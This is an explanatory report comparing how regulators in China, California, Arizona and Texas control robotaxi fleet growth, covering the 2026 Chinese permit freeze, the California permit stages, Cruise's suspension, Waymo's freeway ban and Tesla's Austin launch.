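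More remote assistants might not have helped, because an assistant cannot steer a car that is offline. Under the transport ministry's ratio of one assistant to three cars, 100 stopped cars would have had at least 33 assistants, but Baidu would still have needed people who could drive out to each car.

The promised findings did not appear before permits returned. In July, a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily found in early September that Apollo Go had still not published the cause or what it had fixed. A lost link is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

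### From review to freeze

At the 14 April meeting where they ordered local inspections, three ministries also announced plans to evaluate the technology's maturity and safety at the national, local and company levels, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), a policy tracker entry, also records plans for liability rules. Neither account of the meeting mentions a permit freeze.

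Bloomberg first reported the freeze, citing people familiar with the matter. They said companies with Level 4 cars could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities, and that it was unclear how long this would last. Only Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended outright. Pony.ai said its existing services were running normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and WeRide also reported no disruption.

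WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, objected to blanket restrictions and preferred the approach used in aviation, according to a machine-written digest attached to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). Aviation regulators often ground only the type of aircraft that has a fault. Han's objection is reasonable, since WeRide's cars had not stopped. But in April outsiders did not know what had failed, and if the ministries did not know either, they could not rule out the same weakness in other companies' cars. That uncertainty would justify a short general freeze better than a long one.

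The authorities kept writing rules in the meantime. On 6 May, three Chongqing departments issued procedures for testing cars with Level 3 or higher automation on motorways (重庆市经济和信息化委员会, *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）*, 2026).

The ministries' review ended in late June, Bloomberg reported, and permits then returned gradually in some cities. One of the first went to Momenta, a Chinese driving-software company, which announced on 21 July that it could begin road tests in Shenzhen (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026). Bloomberg read the restart as a sign that the government was prioritizing advanced technology again, and noted that Shenzhen had just loosened its rules. The Shenzhen rules are weak evidence for this, because the city's transport bureau (深圳市交通运输局) had already proposed supporting districts that open all their roads to testing in October 2025, before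 the 2026 pause.

Baidu's return to Wuhan was slower and more cautious, in effect repeating some of the early steps of its rollout. Residents saw its cars back on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August people could book rides in three districts, Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone. FintecDaily describes these as outlying areas with simpler traffic, and reports that users in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. Before the outage, the service had covered 3,000 square kilometres.

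Some of this caution may have been Baidu's own. 数智研究社 reports that Baidu's managers had stopped trying to increase test mileage and the number of licences, and now wanted a gross profit.

### Did the freeze of 2026 stop fleets from growing?

Robotaxi fleets kept growing, which suggests that companies could still add cars. Pony.ai had more than 1,700 cars by 24 May, about 250 more than two months earlier, and WeRide's fleet inside China grew by about 200 to roughly 1,000 between late March and the end of April. The two increases come from Caixin's digest, so they are less certain than the totals.

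Timing explains part of this, because both periods began before the outage and companies could still add cars until the freeze took effect sometime in April. WeRide may have added most of its 200 cars before then.

Pony.ai kept adding cars during the freeze. It had 1,975 on 30 June, according to 财经网's *小马智行二季度总营收2.46亿元，Robotaxi业务收入8192万元* (2026), so it added up to 275 in the five weeks after 24 May, when the freeze was fully in force. Its fleet grew by about four cars a day from late March to late May, and by up to seven a day from then until the end of June. The company's September total implies growth of almost nine a day over the following three months. The freeze may have slowed Pony.ai a little, but these figures would also fit a steady increase in factory production.

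Some of the new cars went abroad, where a Chinese freeze has no effect. *Pony AI Inc. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) lists the 1,700 cars under "domestic and overseas deployment". By May, Pony had cars in nine countries and was offering public rides in four markets outside China, according to KrASIA's *Pony.ai raises 2026 robotaxi targets as revenue growth accelerates*. Many of these services were new and probably small, so exports are unlikely to explain all the growth. They cannot explain any of WeRide's 200 cars, because that count covers only China.

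Permits issued before the freeze probably explain most of the growth in reported fleets during it. A company approved for more cars than it has built can keep adding them without a new permit. Pony.ai's permit for its joined zone in Guangzhou dates from April 2026, the month the freeze began. Fleet totals can also include cars that are built but can't yet be used. Without a count of licensed cars by city and month, it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed, or whether some cities applied the freeze loosely.

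Pony.ai did not expect the freeze to hold it back for long. In late May it raised its year-end fleet target from 3,000 to 3,500, according to *Pony.ai reports record quarterly robotaxi revenue, raises revenue outlook and fleet target*. Its robotaxi revenue rose 41% from the first quarter to the second.

The freeze probably mattered more for entry into new cities. In April, Pony.ai said its preparations for Changsha and Hangzhou were going to plan. It received permits for Changsha only around the beginning of December, and those were for road tests (Monika, *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*, 2026). Pony.ai had not published a date for Changsha, so the freeze may not explain the whole delay. But a company entering a city has no earlier permits to use there, and neither does a newcomer like Momenta. Such a freeze therefore favours established companies.

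National totals are consistent with a slowdown in licensing, though they include many vehicles other than robotaxis. By July 2026, the industry ministry had counted more than 20,000 test and demonstration licences and 57,000 kilometres of open roads, according to *工信部：全国累计发放智能网联汽车测试示范牌照超2万张* (陈, 2026). Since August 2024, the length of open roads had grown by almost 80%, but the number of licences had grown by only about a quarter. Two freezes could explain the slower growth in licences, but so could a drop in applications.

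### How the two freezes compare

| | 2024 freeze | 2026 freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Taxi drivers' petition and public anger in Wuhan | About 100 Apollo Go cars stopping at once in Wuhan |
| Length | Several months, until early 2025 | About three months, from April to July |
| Companies affected | Baidu (Scanlon) or all companies (The Star) | All companies with Level 4 cars |
| What stopped | Approvals for new cars and new cities | New cars, new tests and new cities |
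| Existing services | No reported suspension | Baidu suspended in Wuhan, others running |
| Exit condition | None reported | End of a national safety review |
| Effect on fleets | Unclear | Pony.ai and WeRide kept growing |

Bloomberg mentions public worry about jobs as background to the 2026 freeze as well, but the timing suggests that safety was the reason. The ministries acted two weeks after the outage and ordered safety inspections.

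It is harder to judge what they learned from those inspections. The end of a review is a weak condition for resuming permits if outsiders can't see what the review found or what a company had to fix. In September, the ministry promised better safety evaluation and a safety management platform, according to *工信部：稳妥推进智能网联汽车生产准入和上路通行试点* (崔, 2026). By then, permits had been back for two months.

The new mandatory standard for automated driving contains the clearest technical response. The draft that officials completed in June requires a car to handle a lost connection without remote help, 数智研究社 reports. This requirement directly addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan. But the standard takes effect only in July 2027, a year after cities began issuing permits again.

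## How does California decide when a robotaxi company may grow?

A robotaxi company needs permits from two state agencies before it can sell driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads and whether they need a safety operator. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the cars may carry passengers and whether the company may charge them. Cities issue neither permit, unlike in China.

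*Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's draft ruling, traces the split between the DMV and the CPUC to existing law. The legislature put the DMV in charge of driverless cars on public roads in 2014. The CPUC already licensed companies that carry people for money by prior arrangement, legally called charter-party carriers, and robotaxi companies fell into that class. In practice, the DMV judges how the car drives, and the CPUC judges how the company looks after its passengers.

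### The permits in order

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and deployment, which means use outside a test programme. The CPUC issues four more permits, each of which requires a DMV permit. The CPUC created its two pilot permits in 2018 and its two deployment permits in 2020, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

| CPUC permit | DMV permit it requires | Safety operator aboard | Fares |
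|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Testing with a driver | yes | no |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | no | no |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | yes | yes |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | no | yes |

A company starts with the DMV's permit for testing with an operator, which is valid throughout the state. It must show, through insurance or a bond, that it could pay damages after a crash. Before it carries passengers, it must attest to the CPUC that its fleet has 30 days of experience on California roads.

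To offer free rides with no operator aboard, a company needs the DMV's driverless testing permit and a link that lets passengers reach remote staff at any time. It must also file a passenger safety plan and report to the CPUC every quarter.

Paid driverless rides take the most paperwork. The company first applies to the DMV for a deployment permit and describes the operating domain it designed the cars for. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The company then sends the CPUC an "advice letter", a filing borrowed from utility regulation. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists what must accompany the letter, including the DMV permit, insurance and the passenger safety plan. The plan includes how riders find the right car, what the company does if someone threatens them, and how disabled passengers get the same protection.

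The commissioners vote on a company's first letter. If the company later changes its service in a way that affects the safety plan, it sends a revised plan to the CPUC's staff, who check only whether the plan meets rules the commissioners have already set. Staff can therefore approve an expansion from one city to half the state without a commissioners' vote, unless an opponent asks the commissioners to review it.

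### Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, went through these steps faster than Waymo. In February 2022 both received permission to charge for rides with a safety operator aboard (CPUC, 2022). That June, Cruise became the first company in the state allowed to charge for driverless rides. Its permit covered about 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 pm and 6 am. Waymo did not receive its permit for free driverless rides until November 2022, and applied to charge for them on 12 December.

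On 10 August 2023 the commissioners approved both companies' applications. Waymo could now charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County, and Cruise could run its paid service throughout the city at all hours.

San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) asked the CPUC to reconsider Waymo's approval. The SFMTA objected that the approval set no limits on area, hours or fleet size, and did not require Waymo to report how often its cars obstructed streets. It also considered the advice-letter process too informal to produce an adequate record of evidence. Waymo's approval survived a legal challenge, but the CPUC adopted new reporting requirements in November 2024.

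The DMV acted on Cruise much sooner. Eight days after the other agency voted to let Cruise expand its hours, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while investigating recent incidents, including a collision with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night. The DMV's action amounted to a fleet cap, though formally it was only a request.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but here it made her injuries worse. The cars that stopped in Wuhan may be a similar case.

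The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were an unreasonable risk and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials only the video up to the first stop, and that the officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. The CPUC's permits depend on the DMV's, and the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists all three of Cruise's as suspended. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

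The small night-time fleet of 2022 limited how much harm Cruise's cars could do, but fourteen months of paid service did not reveal this fault because it appeared only in an unusual sequence of events. The dispute over the video also shows that a regulator relying on a company's own account of a crash can learn only what the company chooses to tell it. Still, the DMV tightened Cruise's limits twice within three months, each time after crashes, which fits the safety explanation of the pace better than the other two. It did not restrict Waymo in response, whereas China's 2026 freeze applied to all companies.

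### How long Waymo waited

Waymo has since expanded its California permit three times. The CPUC's 2026 letter gives the dates of each step.

| Area | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, part of San Mateo County | before filing | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
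| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The first approval needed a vote and took eight months. Staff approved the next two expansions in less than two months each. However, opponents of the Los Angeles expansion asked for a review, and the commissioners did not confirm it until June 2024.

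The latest expansion, which also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, took far longer. Staff waited three months before asking Waymo for more information about children riding alone and passengers' safety during major disruptions. Waymo answered in two weeks, and staff took another three months to approve the plan. Waymo also added to the delay by filing 68 days after the DMV's approval, compared with eight or nine days the previous two times.

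According to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), the approval now covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo said it would expand gradually and prepare San Diego first. The permit had probably been holding it back in San Diego. The permit is less likely to explain when Waymo added areas in Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area in late October, because by then it had held the new approval for ten weeks.

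### The DMV's rules of April 2026

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, a year after publishing its first draft, and describes the main changes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with an operator before testing it without one, then complete another 50,000 driverless miles before deployment. Heavy vehicles, which California had previously barred, need 500,000 miles at each stage. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*.

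For a light vehicle, each stage requires nearly three times as many test miles as the one in Shenzhen's draft rules, but a large company can still pass it quickly. Ten test cars that each drive 125 miles a day would finish in 40 days. Sidley notes that no other state requires a set number of test miles, and that research suggests it takes hundreds of millions of miles or more to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

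The new requirement for a safety case may slow companies more. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The DMV requires evidence on at least 14 topics and can hire outside experts to help evaluate it. According to the law firm Covington, companies objected that the requirement was broader than the industry's own standards, but the DMV kept it. The federal road-safety agency asks only for voluntary self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. Companies tend to fill these with general descriptions.

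The DMV can refuse a deployment permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", but it has not defined that term. A company can therefore complete all its required miles and still not know whether its evidence will be enough. It can face the same uncertainty again as it grows. Seven kinds of change require a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, and the company may have to meet further mileage and safety-case requirements to get one.

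Once its cars are in service, a company must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare an exclusion zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. This should help when working cars are in the way of a fire engine, but it may not help with cars that are offline, as those in Wuhan may have been.

Since July, police officers have been able to issue a formal notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The rules also require a special permit for people who drive the cars remotely. Remote assistants need an ordinary driving licence and training, though an earlier draft would have required permits for them too.

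Companies must now report more kinds of data, including collisions, hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck. They also report miles travelled, so officials can work out crash rates.

Under the new rules, the DMV can also order limits on a company's fleet size, service area, speed or operation in bad weather. In 2023, before it had this power, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

The rules may not last in their current form. The California branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, has promised to challenge them in court. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would stop states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems whose makers have developed a safety case.

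### Waymo leaves the freeways

In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways but did not suspend its service. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

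On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways. The ban covers both driverless testing and public service (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV said it acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that its cars had not hit anything or hurt anyone on Highway 101.

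Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, where the DMV has no authority. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once in 2026, Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The DMV suspended Cruise's entire driverless service 22 days after the dragging in 2023. In 2026 it removed Waymo from one type of road six days after the Highway 101 incident, without waiting for an injury. WeRide's chief executive had asked China for a similarly narrow restriction when he objected to its general freeze. A narrow restriction works only if officials know which conditions are dangerous. City streets also have construction zones, but the DMV presumably considers mistakes there less dangerous because cars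 drive more slowly.

### What the CPUC is changing

The CPUC (2025) opened a rulemaking in August 2025 to update its own requirements. Baker published his draft on the first group of issues on 4 September 2026. The commissioners could vote on the draft from 8 October, and it had no legal force until they did.

The CPUC's existing rules for restoring a suspended permit are inconsistent. Its 2018 decision requires the commission to judge for itself whether a pilot service is safe to resume, while its 2020 decision on deployment mentions only the DMV's approval. Under Baker's draft, staff could restore a permit once the DMV had restored its own and the company had shown that it had fixed the problem. Unusual cases could still go to the commissioners. Waymo wanted staff to handle most cases. San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted staff to restore only permits for free rides with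 an operator aboard, and only if the suspension had nothing to do with safety or misleading the commission.

The draft would also make more operating domains public, including maps, hours, speeds, road types and weather limits. Tesla objected that these contain trade secrets, but the DMV already publishes much of this for driverless testing and deployment, so the extra disclosure seems small. Publishing the domains would let outsiders check what a permit allows, which they often can't do in China.

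Los Angeles's transport department wanted companies to drive for another 30 days before carrying passengers on a new type of road, such as a freeway. Baker rejected the proposal because established companies already have experience on the road. Two months later, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways. The city's concern about freeways was reasonable, but another 30 days might not have been enough to reveal the problem with construction zones.

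Tesla has so far taken a different route into California, launching a Bay Area ride service in 2025 with an employee at the wheel to supervise driver-assistance software. California counts a car as autonomous only if it can drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, so Tesla could start with an ordinary charter-party permit and none of the four robotaxi permits. The CPUC may change this, because the rulemaking also covers driver-assistance systems. To charge for driverless rides, Tesla would need the same DMV and CPUC deployment permits as Waymo.

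### Should cities have a say?

San Diego's public transport agency, the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), protested when Waymo applied to expand there in January 2026. It feared that stalled cars would block buses and trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. MTS, which also regulates the city's taxis, argued that Waymo would harm the taxi business. Its taxi committee asked the CPUC to reject the application, partly to protect drivers' jobs. Both MTS and the committee wanted local government to have more control.

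CPUC staff rejected the protests without deciding whether the fears were justified. Under the commission's rules, an opponent can challenge errors in an application but cannot reopen a policy the commissioners have settled. Staff referred questions about road safety to the DMV, and questions about taxis and local control to the rulemaking. Harm to taxi drivers is therefore not a valid reason for California to refuse an expansion. Drivers can still press for rule changes, and ride-hail workers have joined local officials in doing so, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

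On 14 September 2026, a month after Waymo's approval, San Diego's city council unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The vote came amid recent reports of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews, according to *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026). The resolution is a request and does not limit Waymo's service. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials repeated the request in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

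The best argument for local control is that a city bears much of the burden when a robotaxi fails. Its buses wait behind the stalled car, and its fire crews have to get around it. A city also knows which junctions and trolley crossings matter most, while the state approves areas that contain dozens of cities. When MTS complained to the CPUC about blocked trolley tracks, staff considered the issue outside their authority, so MTS had to take its complaint to another agency.

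Waymo's main argument against local control is that a city veto would make the rules vary from city to city. The CPUC rejected such a veto in its 2020 decision, according to Waymo. Robotaxi trips often cross city boundaries, so one city's refusal could cut a service zone in two, much as the old boundary in Guangzhou did. A veto would also affect people who want the service. The CPUC received 29 letters in support of Waymo's expansion, from groups that included organisations for blind people, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and San Diego's regional chamber of commerce. Many of the letters described Waymo's work with the community, so they may not represent public opinion.

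A city with a veto could also use it to protect taxi companies while citing safety. MTS made both arguments in the same protest, and it would be hard to tell which one had led to a refusal. A narrower power, such as closing particular trolley crossings to robotaxis, would address the safety concern and make it harder for a city to shut out a competitor.

Local authorities already have some narrow powers of this kind. Emergency officials can clear an area, and airports can refuse robotaxi pickups. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports that the CPUC voted 5–0 to drop its approval step for airport rides, but companies still need the airport's consent. San Francisco owns its airport, so it has more control over robotaxis there than on its streets.

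## What set the pace in Arizona and Texas?

Neither Arizona nor Texas requires robotaxi companies to win approval in stages, and neither caps fleets or sets service zones. Fleets in both states still didn't grow quickly once the law allowed them, which suggests that permits aren't the main thing slowing robotaxis elsewhere. Waymo took more than two and a half years to open a driverless service to the public in Arizona after the state explicitly allowed one, and Tesla had only 42 driverless cars in Texas nearly a year after its launch there.

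### What Arizona asks of a company

Governor Doug Ducey signed Arizona's first order on self-driving cars in August 2015. The order directed state agencies to support testing and required a licensed employee or contractor to "monitor and operate" the vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. It also created an oversight committee, which first met a year later (Arizona Department of Transportation, *Self-Driving Vehicles Oversight Committee to hold its first meeting*, 2016). The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee* connects the committee to the governor's mission of creating jobs and economic growth.

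In December 2016, Uber moved its test cars to Arizona after refusing to apply for a testing permit in California. The Arizona Department of Transportation welcomed the company in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), which advertised "no special permits or licensing required". By late 2017, Waymo was running some cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, so officials evidently did not think the 2015 order required a person in the driver's seat.

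Ducey's second order, issued on 1 March 2018, dealt with such cars directly. About 600 self-driving cars were on Arizona's roads at the time, according to Rose Law Group Reporter (2018). In 2021 the legislature turned much of the order into a statute, which passed the House 59–0 and the Senate 26–1 (Arizona House of Representatives, *HB 2813*).

The Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles* requires two documents from anyone who wants to run a car without a human driver. One is a plan that tells police how to deal with the car. The other is a written statement that acknowledges four things:

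- The car meets federal safety standards, or has an exemption.
- If the driving system fails, the car will bring itself to a safe stop.
- The car can obey traffic laws, and the company may be fined if it doesn't.
- The car has the usual title, registration and insurance.

The company doesn't have to prove any of this, and the statute sets no test for officials to run before the cars start operating. The state can order the company to stop operating until it submits any missing document. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs the ordinary ride-hailing permit, which Waymo received in early 2018, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cities and counties cannot add their own requirements, though airports can.

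### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, seventeen days after Ducey signed the second order, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The safety operator had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving. The board listed the operator's distraction first among the causes, but also blamed Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

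Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Arizona programme in May. The suspension did not apply to other companies. In October, Ducey created a research institute on automated-vehicle safety, overseen by the Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development agency (MotorWeek, *Arizona Govenor Signs Off on Automated Mobility Institute*, 2018). His chief of staff said the state had not been wrong to allow testing before it had answers to some safety questions.

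The 2021 statute would not have required either document from Uber, because both apply only to cars without a human driver, and Uber's had one. The statute would probably also make it harder for a governor to stop a company within eight days. Under the 2018 order, the state was to suspend a company's permission if it broke any applicable law, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The statute's enforcement section, published in Justia's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025), requires evidence that a vehicle is "not in safe mechanical condition" and endangers people. A bad decision by the software may not count as a mechanical problem. Officials must also give the company time to fix the fault, and must lift a suspension once the company certifies that it has.

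State lawmakers have since proposed stricter rules. A 2025 bill would have banned paid rides in driverless cars, and a 2026 bill would have required a person in the car who could take over, according to summaries by the bill tracker LegiPlex. Waymo was still running its Phoenix service in autumn 2026.

### Waymo in Phoenix and San Francisco

Waymo began carrying selected residents of the Phoenix suburbs in April 2017. It started charging in December 2018, but at first most riders came from that group and safety operators stayed in the cars. In early 2020, only 5 to 10 percent of its rides had no operator. The company paused the service in March because of the pandemic. It reopened in October to the general public, with only driverless rides, in an area of about 130 square kilometres.

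| Step | Phoenix area | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Selected riders, operator aboard | April 2017 | August 2021 |
| Fares, operator aboard | December 2018 | February 2022 (permit) |
| Driverless rides for the public | October 2020 | November 2022 (permit, free rides only) |
| Paid driverless rides for the public | October 2020 | August 2023 (permit) |
| No waiting list | October 2020 | June 2024 |

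San Francisco got paid driverless rides 34 months after Arizona. California's rules explain some of the delay. Until late 2020, the state had no permit that let a robotaxi company charge passengers, and by then Waymo had been charging in Arizona for almost two years. But Waymo did not apply to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until December 2022, six months after Cruise had received its permit under the same rules. The state took eight months to decide. Waymo had also held a California permit since October 2018 to test cars without an operator on streets around Mountain View, south of San Francisco. After the August 2023 approval, Waymo took ten months to drop its waiting list.

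Difficult streets probably explain more of the 34-month gap between the Phoenix suburbs and San Francisco than permits do. The suburbs have wide, straight roads and little rain, while San Francisco has steep hills, fog and many more pedestrians. Downtown Phoenix is a useful comparison because it is busier than the suburbs but has the same state rules. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public there in late 2022, two years after the suburbs, and began paid driverless service in San Francisco less than a year later. If downtown Phoenix is a fair stand-in for San Francisco, about two years of the gap come from the streets and Waymo's own choices, and less than one year from permits. This estimate is rough because San Francisco is harder to drive in than downtown Phoenix.

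The pandemic explains little of the gap because it interrupted work in both places. It may even have brought driverless rides to Phoenix sooner, since an operator sharing a car with passengers had become a health risk.

The rules may also have had an indirect effect that this comparison doesn't show. A company has a reason to send its engineers to a state where it can charge passengers rather than one where it can't. Waymo might have been ready for San Francisco sooner if it had been able to earn money there in 2018.

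Arizona no longer has Waymo's largest fleet, despite any head start it gained. Los Angeles is a much bigger market than Phoenix and now has far more Waymo cars. California's permits did not stop Waymo from growing there.

### Texas before and after its 2025 law

The Texas Legislature passed its first law on driverless cars in 2017. A car could drive itself on public roads if it could obey traffic laws, carried a recording device, met federal standards, and had registration and insurance. Companies needed no special permit, and neither cities nor state agencies could add rules. General Motors and Waymo testified for the bill, and nobody testified against it, according to the House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017). Some opponents thought even these rules might hold the technology back. Others wanted the law to require more insurance,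 in case small companies that converted ordinary cars could not pay for the damage they caused. Another proposal that year would have made companies keep safety records and send summaries to state and federal agencies (Texas Legislature), but the final law did not include this.

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin under these rules on 22 June 2025. The service started with about a dozen Model Ys, each with an observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Several Democratic state lawmakers had asked Tesla to wait for a stricter law due to take effect in September, but the state had no power to make the company wait.

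That law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, requires companies to get state authorization to carry people or goods commercially without a human driver. It took effect on 1 September 2025, but the requirement became enforceable only on 28 May 2026, ninety days after the last of the detailed rules (Texas DMV, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). Operating without authorization is a criminal offence, and each day counts as a separate offence.

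An applicant in Texas must acknowledge in writing that its cars meet the conditions of the 2017 law and can stop safely if the driving system fails. It must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for emergency crews, which explains how to reach the company's staff, tow the car and tell whether it is driving itself. If the application is complete, the Texas DMV "shall approve" it. The authorization is free, never expires, and sets no minimum mileage and no limit on fleet size, area or hours. The law also exempts driverless cars from the rule that ride-hailing vehicles must have four doors, which removes a possible obstacle for Tesla's two-seat Cybercab.

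The Texas DMV relies on a company's own statement, so the company can largely decide when its technology is ready. Tesla had classified its cars as Level 2 before certifying them as Level 4, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). The law does not require anyone to check whether the software had improved enough to justify the change.

### Tesla grew faster under the stricter law

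In May 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected to start with about 10 cars in Austin and probably reach 1,000 "within a few months", InsideEVs reports. That autumn, he aimed for 500 there by the end of the year (Insurance Journal, 2026). Instead, Tesla gave its first rides without an observer in January 2026, using one car, and had eight such cars a month later. When Texas published its first official count on 28 May, Tesla had 42 cars, compared with 577 for Waymo and 317 for Avride, a smaller competitor (Quartz, 2026).

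No Texas rule had kept Tesla's fleet that small. The company had chosen to keep observers in its cars for seven months, presumably because it did not yet trust the software without them.

Both Tesla's and Waymo's Texas fleets grew after the authorization requirement took effect. By mid-November, Tesla had about 36 times as many cars on the state register as in May, and Waymo's total had more than doubled. The new law probably did not cause this growth, but it clearly did not prevent it. Tesla began putting Cybercabs into service in September, and by then they made up just over half of its registered fleet. The timing of registrations also seems to follow factory deliveries more than official decisions. IT之家 reports that the number of registered Cybercabs stayed at 573 from late October until 17 November, when Tesla added 200 in one day.

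### What officials can still do

Officials in Texas and Arizona mostly act after something goes wrong. Police can ticket the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. In Texas, the public has been able to check a company's authorization and report dangerous driving to the state since late May 2026 (Texas DMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026).

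The Texas DMV can also restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization, but only if a car is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to robotaxis that blocked first responders, but the injury standard could exclude many of the cases that worry emergency crews, such as a car that holds up an ambulance for two minutes.

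The procedure is slow too. The department must give the company a reasonable time to correct the problem. If the company doesn't, the department issues a decision, which takes effect on the eleventh day unless the company asks for a review. A company that loses the review can request a hearing, and if the state does not hold it within 60 days, the authorization returns automatically. The department can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork, but not for dangerous driving. California's freeway ban on Waymo took only six days. Because the company then stopped using freeways elsewhere too, Texas and Arizona got a similar result without using their own procedures.

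Federal officials provide another check. After the flood-water incident in Texas in April 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles, according to a headline linked by ABC13 Houston. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and regulators can examine the evidence afterwards. The federal road-safety agency began auditing how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, which has no manual controls, on 3 September 2026, the day the company put the first ones into commercial service in Austin (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit did not require Tesla to delay the launch.

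### What the public cannot see

Before May 2026, Texas did not publish a count of driverless cars. The register now lists each company's cars, but not where they operate or whether they carry passengers. The authorization does not require companies to report miles driven, so Texas, unlike California, cannot calculate crash rates from its own records.

The companies publish mileage voluntarily, but on different schedules. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) describes the confusion this caused in October. Tesla reported 438,000 driverless miles in Austin for the week ending 18 October, and Musk declared victory over Waymo, which had averaged 406,000 a week there from April to June. Waymo publishes its data about three months after each quarter ends, so nobody outside the company knew how far its cars had driven in Austin that October week.

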